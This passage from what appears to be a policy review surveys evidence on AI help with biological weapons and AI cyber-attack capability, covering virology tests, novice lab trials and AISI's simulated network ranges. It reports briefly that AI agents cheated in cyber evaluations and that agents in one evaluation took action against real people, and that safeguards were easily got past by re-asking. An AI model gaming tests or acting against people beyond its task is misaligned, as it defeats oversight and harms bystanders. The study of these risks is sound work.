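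### The virology test

The best-known result from outside government comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed to measure how well someone can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence that models can supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people usually acquire only by working in a laboratory.

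This finding challenges a common argument for why dangerous biology was out of reach for most people. According to that argument, the facts are in published papers, but scientists teach one another in person the small adjustments that make an experiment work. The First Key Update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), adds that o3's success drew on knowledge that virologists consider rare. A model can therefore learn at least some of this know-how from text, though the same conclusion doesn't extend to manual skill.

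o3 outperformed 94% of the experts, but that does not mean it answered 94% of the questions correctly. On a hard test, a model can outperform nearly everyone and still make many mistakes, some of which could be serious for a user who lacks the knowledge to recognise bad advice.

AISI also tested models on image questions, including a virology task, and like SecureBio found them at or above expert level at troubleshooting in 2025. AISI wrote its own questions, so a flaw peculiar to SecureBio's test would not explain both findings. Both tests share a limitation, which is that neither involved carrying out the models' advice.

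Developers use the virology test too, but their scores are difficult to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three developers used the virology test, but OpenAI and Google used an early version with a slightly different set of questions. The reports also left out much of the information needed to interpret the scores. Google's report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. These omissions prevent outsiders from checking the scores, though they don't show that the scores were wrong.

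### AI research assistants

In AISI's tests, a person or a script sets one task at a time. But several research groups have built "AI co-scientists", systems of language models that carry out a series of research steps, such as reviewing the literature, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing data. Bengio and colleagues report that some of these systems can independently do work that used to take teams of experts weeks or months. For example, an AI system replicated complex results in research on antimicrobial resistance.

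In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that co-scientists can rediscover findings that scientists have made but not yet published. This is a stronger test than answering questions about known results, because a model can't have memorised a paper written after its training. It is still easier than open-ended discovery, because the testers choose a problem they know has an answer and can recognise that answer among the system's suggestions.

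Other studies are less favorable. The First Key Update describes an evaluation of a system that wrote research papers by itself. Many of the system's experiments failed, its literature reviews were shallow, and it occasionally invented results. Research ideas from AI systems also scored lower on quality than human ideas that were later published. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the systems complement human researchers rather than replace them.

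Some of the physical work is also becoming easier to delegate. In cloud laboratories, machines carry out experiments that customers order remotely, which can cut the time for certain experiments from months to hours. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an automated laboratory that completed 20 rounds of design improvement in two months, work that would have taken six to twelve months by hand. Together with a capable model, such facilities could reduce the need for manual skill, which has been one of the main barriers to misuse. However, the machines break down, and people still have to supervise them. As of January 2025, nobody had systematically tested whether robots could perform the specific laboratory skills that a biological weapon would require.

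### Specialised biological design tools

Besides language models, scientists use AI models trained on DNA, proteins or chemical structures. These models can predict how molecules behave or design new ones. The Trends Report says little about them because AISI mainly tests language models, so the International Report is the better source.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, raised the accuracy of predictions of how proteins bind to small molecules from 42% to 90% during 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that attach to their targets up to 300 times more strongly than existing alternatives, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Such proteins could make medicines effective at lower doses, but the same precision could make a toxin more harmful. Researchers had already taken a tool meant to make molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes,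 used it to make them more toxic.

In 2025, researchers used a biological AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the first case of generative AI design at the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria and not humans, which is an important limit, but the work showed that AI design had moved from single proteins to a complete, functioning virus. Designs from such tools often fail and have to be tested in a laboratory, so the tools save time but still require skilled experimental work.

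A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards against misuse. Another study judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the leading tools were both. These figures depend on how the researchers defined misuse potential and which tools they included, but even a fairly large error in the 3% figure would leave most tools without safeguards.

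This is partly because a chatbot can refuse a request that mentions a weapon, but a protein design tool receives a description of a molecule, which gives no such clue to the user's purpose. The same properties may make a design both dangerous and useful in medicine. Some developers have left data on pathogens out of training, but other researchers later added such data to models of this kind for beneficial purposes. Someone with worse intentions could do the same with any model that is free to download.

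Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a second line of defence, because a digital design is harmless until someone makes it. Companies that sell DNA can compare each order with known hazards. One study found that some screening software missed many AI-designed sequences that would work like a known hazard but looked different, and that updates could raise detection to about 97%. Screening at that level would stop most such orders, but only at companies that use it, and many are not required to.

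For now, many of the tools are too complex for novices. Developers are adding chat interfaces, and language models can increasingly operate the tools for the user, so the language models that AISI tests could give more people access to them. There is little research on how much difference this makes. Bengio and colleagues note that most evaluations cover one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several, so they consider it unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk. AISI's plasmid test is a partial exception, because it measures how well a language model uses other software. The models tested were good at finding the parts but poor at putting them together.

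### Evidence from 2026

The International Report's judgement became firmer over the period. In January 2025, it described the practical value of AI-written plans to novices as uncertain. In October, the First Key Update said that AI systems "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, but called the evidence limited and contested because many studies lacked peer review or independent replication. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this.

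In 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4, providing a partial update to AISI's biology results. Its questions range from general biology to practical troubleshooting, and many require the model to select every correct answer or write a full answer. SecureBio found that the models had strong high-level reasoning but blind spots on dual-use topics, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. It had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the models' safeguards.

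SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern for biosecurity. Its work covers one company's models and is neither an official assessment nor a peer-reviewed study. It is still relevant to a question the International Report leaves open, whether AI mainly enables novices or makes experts more effective. Experts can spot wrong answers and already have the laboratory skills that a chatbot can't provide, so a model with gaps in its knowledge may still help them considerably.

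## Do high test scores mean a novice could do the laboratory work?

On the evidence from 2025, a model that outscores specialists on written tests does not turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. In recent trials where people answered questions or planned biological work on paper, those with a model usually did much better than those with only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial, people with a model and people with only the internet were about equally likely to finish the main sequence of tasks. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the model.

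Besides a correct plan, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a working laboratory and the right materials, some of which governments control. They then have to carry out delicate procedures over weeks and notice when something has gone wrong. A model can advise on all of this, but it can't provide the equipment or the manual skill.

The legal limits on weapons research apply to these trials too, so researchers give people harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. These tasks require many of the same techniques as weapons work, but usually leave out the controlled materials and the need for secrecy. According to Bengio and colleagues, the relevant data is also often classified, so governments may know more than the public trials show.

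### Trials on paper

Early trials found little benefit from using AI models. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to plan a biological threat, and gave some of them GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues say that such studies had small and possibly unrepresentative samples, and that better models soon made the studies out of date.

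AISI later found a much larger effect, 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The whole interval is above 1, the value that would mean no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

How much this raises the success rate depends on how well the internet group did. If half of that group succeeded, its odds would be 1, and odds of 4.7 would mean a success rate of about 82%, which is only 1.6 times as high. In general, if p is the internet group's success rate and R is the odds ratio, the success rate with a model is:

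R × p / (1 − p + R × p)

The table applies this formula to four possible starting points, using AISI's estimate and both ends of its interval.

| Internet group's success rate | With a model, if R = 2.8 | If R = 4.7 | If R = 7.9 | Ratio of success rates at R = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 20% | 29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 41% | 54% | 66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 74% | 82% | 89% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 92% | 95% | 97% | 1.2 |

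AISI did not publish the success rates, so any of these rows could be close to the truth. In the first row, few people could do the task without a model, but a fair number could with its help. In the last row, most people could already do the task without a model.

Another trial reported an odds ratio that readers can easily mistake for a ratio of success rates. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The abstract uses the odds ratio when it describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" than those without, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim.

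Novices still gained a lot from using models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts using the internet scored 22%. But the models usually scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices often failed to get the best answer from a model, or got it and did not recognise it. They don't seem to have had much trouble with safeguards, since about 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

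The models made no clear difference on one virology design task, for which every participant received the scientific paper describing the underlying system. The internet group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper let participants read it instead of searching the literature, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and assembling the right information, and a person who already has the key source gains less.

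The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report bases its view that models can substantially help with weapons development partly on a trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic designed, ran and interpreted the trial itself. Participants worked on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, either with models that lacked the usual safeguards or with the internet alone. They produced written plans and did no laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues describe the models' help as substantial. Zhang and colleagues say the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections. They also criticise earlier uplift trials, including those by developers, for sample sizes as small as 8 to 10 people, because one or two unusually able participants can noticeably change the average in groups of that size.

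### Trials at the bench

A small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows how hard it is to measure practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to insert a plasmid into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. Five people had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

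On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the three-day experiment, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but also reports that only one more person in that group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make it two. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

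The researchers call the study a pilot and do not claim statistical significance. Their observations are more informative than the scores. In preparatory work, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 set-up seemed to solve this, but its long answers slowed people down.

AISI has run its own laboratory studies and reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no success rate for people without a model, so some of the novices might have succeeded anyway, and the result doesn't establish uplift. Heavier use may not have caused the success either, since determined people may both ask more questions and work harder at the bench. AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of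 these results, but it doesn't seem to have published a fuller account.

The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

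The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling two plasmids, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stands in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a type that scientists use in gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no method, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

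Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The researchers and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected far more people to complete it.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, predicted by specialists and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
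| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Keeping cells alive, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models seemed to help most with keeping cells alive. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Among all participants, the difference fell just short of significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

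Because few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI access could plausibly have made success modestly less likely, made no difference, or made it more than two and a half times as likely. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

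### Do the results conflict?

A person can write a feasible protocol and still fail to carry it out, so AISI's result and the Massachusetts trial's result can both be right. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the trial's core sequence by 4.7, as AISI found for writing feasible protocols, about 25% of the group with models, or 19 people, should have finished, but only four did. A benefit of that size is hard to reconcile with the trial, whose interval allows at most a 2.62-fold increase in the success rate. The lower end of AISI's interval, an odds ratio of 2.8, would mean a 2.5-fold increase, which is just within the trial's interval. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and people.

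The Massachusetts trial also does not show that models had no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes only that a large effect is unlikely.

The step-by-step results are more favourable to the models. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the last one in plasmid assembly. Getting further is an advantage, because a person who reaches the later stages may succeed with more time. But a sequence fails if any one stage fails, so better results at the early stages did little to help people complete it while most were stuck on the plasmids or the virus.

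The models gave poor advice on plasmid assembly too. They often produced wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong reagents. People with access to models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. AISI found a similar weakness when the models it tested had to design plasmids without human help.

Heavier use of the models did not clearly help either. In the Massachusetts trial, participants who exchanged more text with the models were not reliably better at keeping cells alive, whereas AISI reported that people who used a model more did better. The Massachusetts estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate link, and AISI has not published the size of the link it found.

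The International Report's statement that AI could give substantially more help than the internet doesn't take account of the largest bench trial, the Massachusetts trial, which came out on 18 February 2026, 15 days after the report. Bengio and colleagues mention a further trial, jointly funded by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet available. This is probably the Massachusetts trial, because the forum was one of its funders.

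### The dispute over practical skill

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who think novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that non-experts still lack the necessary tacit knowledge and experimental skill. The low completion rates in Massachusetts support this view, especially as the trial removed several obstacles. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than they would be in reality.

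Models may also be a poor way to learn manual skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description of it. People with models also rated them as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

But the trial also offers some support for an analysis, mentioned in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, arguing that researchers have overstated the barrier of tacit knowledge. Keeping cells alive takes sterile technique and an eye for whether they look healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group kept their cells alive without a mentor or a model, a much better result than the researchers had expected. Assembling the plasmids, in contrast, depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and reagents, a problem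 of information and reasoning that better models could help with.

Trials that use stand-in tasks could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. A real pathogen might be harder to produce than the harmless virus in the trial, and a real attacker would have to work without attracting attention. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, a team, or some training in biology. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that each trial should start from an explicit description of the attacker it is meant to represent, because the skills and equipment that matter depend on the attacker and what they are trying to do.

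### Trials with newer models

Critics of the sceptics usually reply that models have improved since the trials. This is true of the Massachusetts study, which ended in August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 only on day 35. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because people are getting better at using AI and developers are building tools that make fewer errors with DNA sequences.

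No public trial appears to have tested novices at the bench with models released in 2026. The available trials of these models tested planning. Anthropic ran one with 33 PhD biologists for its Claude Mythos Preview system card. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but reviewers did not judge even the best plans fully workable. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which novices used either the company's open-weight model Beam or its competitor Kimi K3. Reflection AI wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from comparable open-weight models. Comparing the two models can help answer that, but it doesn't measure how much either helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone.

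Large trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. The Massachusetts results came out six months after the laboratory work ended. AISI also commissioned a randomised trial on cyber attack, which RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes. The trial had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

The bench trials also leave out people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with a basic university education in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They would also be more likely to catch a wrong DNA sequence before ordering the materials.

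## How much did AI models improve at cyber attack, and how fast?

A cyber attack takes place on computers, so a model with suitable tools can do much of the work itself. In biology, a model mainly advises a person, who still needs materials and manual skill. Tests of cyber ability therefore resemble the real task more closely than written virology questions do.

These tests show rapid improvement. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time on tasks suited to someone early in a security career. Two years later, the rate was 50%. During 2026, models took over entire simulated company networks, including one that AISI had hardened and expected to withstand every model released that year. The tests have not shown that a model could do the same to a well-run organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

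### The four difficulty levels

AISI's cyber suite tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software, along with related skills such as developing malware. Defenders need many of the same skills, because they have to find the weaknesses before attackers do. The table describes the four difficulty levels that AISI uses. It also shows how many tasks there are at each level in the set of 70 for comparing old and new models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

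| Level | Who could do the task | Tasks in the set of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years in security, a less skilled hacker for hire or an opportunistic criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years in security, or a specialist such as a ransomware developer | 19 |
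| Expert | Someone with at least ten years' experience and deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

The apprentice level matters because people at that level already commit real crimes. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from below 9% in late 2023 to an average of 50% in 2025.

An average of 50% could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task on about half of its attempts. The second case would be more worrying, because an attacker can try again. With a 50% chance each time, a model would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time. The published average doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

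No model could complete an expert-level task until April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on these tasks, 20 times the cap it uses when it measures time horizons. The exact percentage is less informative than the rise from zero, because AISI has few tasks this hard. In the set of 70 tasks, each expert-level task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of a model's score at that level.

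### Public benchmarks and competitions

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) relies on evidence from outside AISI and reports rising scores on four public benchmarks of cyber skill. Models also made large gains on AISI's private tasks, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

Bengio and colleagues also cite competition results, one of which is misleading. They credit an AI agent with finding 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition's software. The figure matches the results that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced for its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. But that 77% was the combined total for all seven finalists, whose automated systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. The contest was also about defence, and the systems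 had to repair the flaws as well as find them.

The International Report also mentions an AI agent that finished in the top 5% of teams at a different event, a 2025 contest called AI vs. Humans. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the offensive abilities of AI, entered AI teams in the contest, which attracted about 400 teams. Neither contest showed a single system that both found three quarters of the flaws in real software and beat nearly all its human rivals.

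The correction weakens the evidence about individual systems but not the evidence of progress. In DARPA's semi-final a year earlier, the systems found only 37% of the planted flaws.

### How the estimate of speed changed

AISI also tracks cyber progress through time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a given probability. In early 2023, the best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same chance on tasks that take more than an hour. The Trends Report estimates that the time horizon doubled roughly every eight months and calls this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress was at least that fast. These figures are consistent if the models started at five or six minutes, because three and a half doublings over 28 months would bring them to about an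 hour.

AISI revised the estimate within months, in its 2026 post on the speed of cyber progress.

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | What AISI measured |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | Time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | Time horizons at 80% reliability since late 2024 |
| May 2026 | No new estimate | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both earlier trends |

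The shorter doubling time may partly reflect the period covered. The February estimate starts when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, while the Trends Report's chart goes back to 2023. If progress was slower before reasoning models, leaving out the early period would shorten the doubling time even without any new acceleration. The different reliability levels don't explain the change, because AISI found the same eight-month doubling time at both 50% and 80% reliability in November.

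AISI made the 4.7-month estimate internally but did not publish it until May, so for about three months the public estimate implied much slower progress than the one AISI was using. By May, the latest models had already exceeded the new estimate.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every eight months, it would have reached about 28 minutes by April 2026. If it had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached about 40. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and AISI estimates that each of those tasks takes an expert at least eight hours. This rough comparison overstates the improvement because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, but starting from a somewhat stronger model would still leave both projections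 far below eight hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster trend.

AISI said that some of the latest models were by this point at the limit of what its task suite could measure. To calculate a time horizon, evaluators need success rates to fall as tasks get longer. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and the new models solved nearly every task shorter than that, so AISI could not tell at what length they would start to fail. Without the token cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons at all.

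A low cap also makes progress look slower than it would with a larger computing budget. The Decoder, describing a later AISI study, reports that newer models gain far more from extra computing than older ones. A low cap therefore holds back the newest models most.

Cheating could also make progress look faster than it was, if newer models cheat more often. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

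METR's results for software tasks suggest that the pace is about right. AISI calculates that they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. METR uses different tasks, but software engineering and cyber attack require overlapping skills, so the two trends would tend to rise together.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as so dangerous that the company launched an initiative of over $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes one of their arguments: GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

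This is a reasonable objection to the idea that releasing such a model must quickly cause a disaster, but a weak one to the claim that capabilities jumped, because two companies can reach the same new level within weeks of each other. AISI found that both models had exceeded the earlier trend. Safeguards on the released models and the time attackers need to adopt a new tool could also help explain the lack of a catastrophe.

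### Attacks on simulated networks

In the cyber range covered by the Trends Report, models increasingly captured the easiest of the first three flags but seldom the second or third. AISI concluded that models still struggled with realistic challenges that require success at several stages.

This conclusion was out of date by April 2026. AISI had built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

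Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's advantage therefore came mostly from the three complete runs.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes technology that controls industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching that technology, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

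In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of the same model and for GPT-5.5. The table also includes the results AISI published in December for its harder range, Zero Energy.

| AISI's report | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
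| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved. AISI concludes that capability can change noticeably between versions of one model without a new release.

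Results depended heavily on how much computing the models used. The Decoder reports that no model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With the 2.5-million-token cap from the time-horizon tests, an evaluator would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

These ranges are undefended, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. In April, it therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

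### The hardened network

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyber defence. This work was interrupted in August 2026, when AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. It resumed most testing around the end of September.

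The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that produces valuable commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI planted a route for the attacker in the earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a path that was not guaranteed to exist. This is closer to the problem a real intruder faces.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI, which makes all three models, says GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

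GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate under these conditions is unlikely to be below about 78%. Engadget, in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Headlines used the fastest time, but the median better reflects what the model normally needed. Neither computing cost would deter many attackers.

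The result surprised AISI, which had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. AISI already had too few difficult short tasks in May, and by December its hardest simulated attack was no longer difficult for the best model it had tested.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI says the models carried out original security research on their own, which it had not seen before, and that this suggests they could do more than the range required. But the range had no human defenders, which made success easier. The results may well be a minimum for what the models can do on a network of this kind, but not for their success against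 an organisation that actively defends its network.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his point that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance to an organisation with weak controls and nobody watching its systems.

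GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, but this may exaggerate the difference between them. A range gives credit for a complete attack only if every stage works, so a modest improvement at the hardest stage could turn constant failure into constant success. A large set of separate problems gives a smoother measure. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test both models on 226 such problems, which use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

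This assessment was unofficial and OpenAI was involved in it, but it helps put AISI's result in context. The success rate more than doubled from one model to the next, which is a large increase. GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the challenges, so they can be used to measure further progress.

### How soon others get the same capability

A company can restrict who uses a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw it, but can do neither once it has published the model's weights. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before attackers can get similar capabilities without restrictions.

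AISI measured this delay in July 2026. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the separate cyber tasks, but on The Last Ones range it only got as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether the models stopped because they lacked a particular cyber skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

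The models' own safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but complied after being asked again a few times. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro's low price is less of an advantage than it seems, because the model didn't get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But someone trying to break into many poorly protected networks might still prefer a cheap, mediocre model to an excellent one that costs much more.

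If the four-to-seven-month gap had held, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because the open-weight models it tested had caught up with models from February, before the large jump in April. In a joint assessment in July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability.

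CAISI had reported a similar gap in 2025, when the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Part of CAISI's job is to compare American systems with foreign ones, so its published work is more informative about which country is ahead than about how close any model is to a dangerous level. The joint work with AISI is useful partly because the British institute has less national stake in the ranking.

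### Attacks in the real world

Governments need to know how attackers are using AI, as well as what models can do in tests. The International Report's evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their models.

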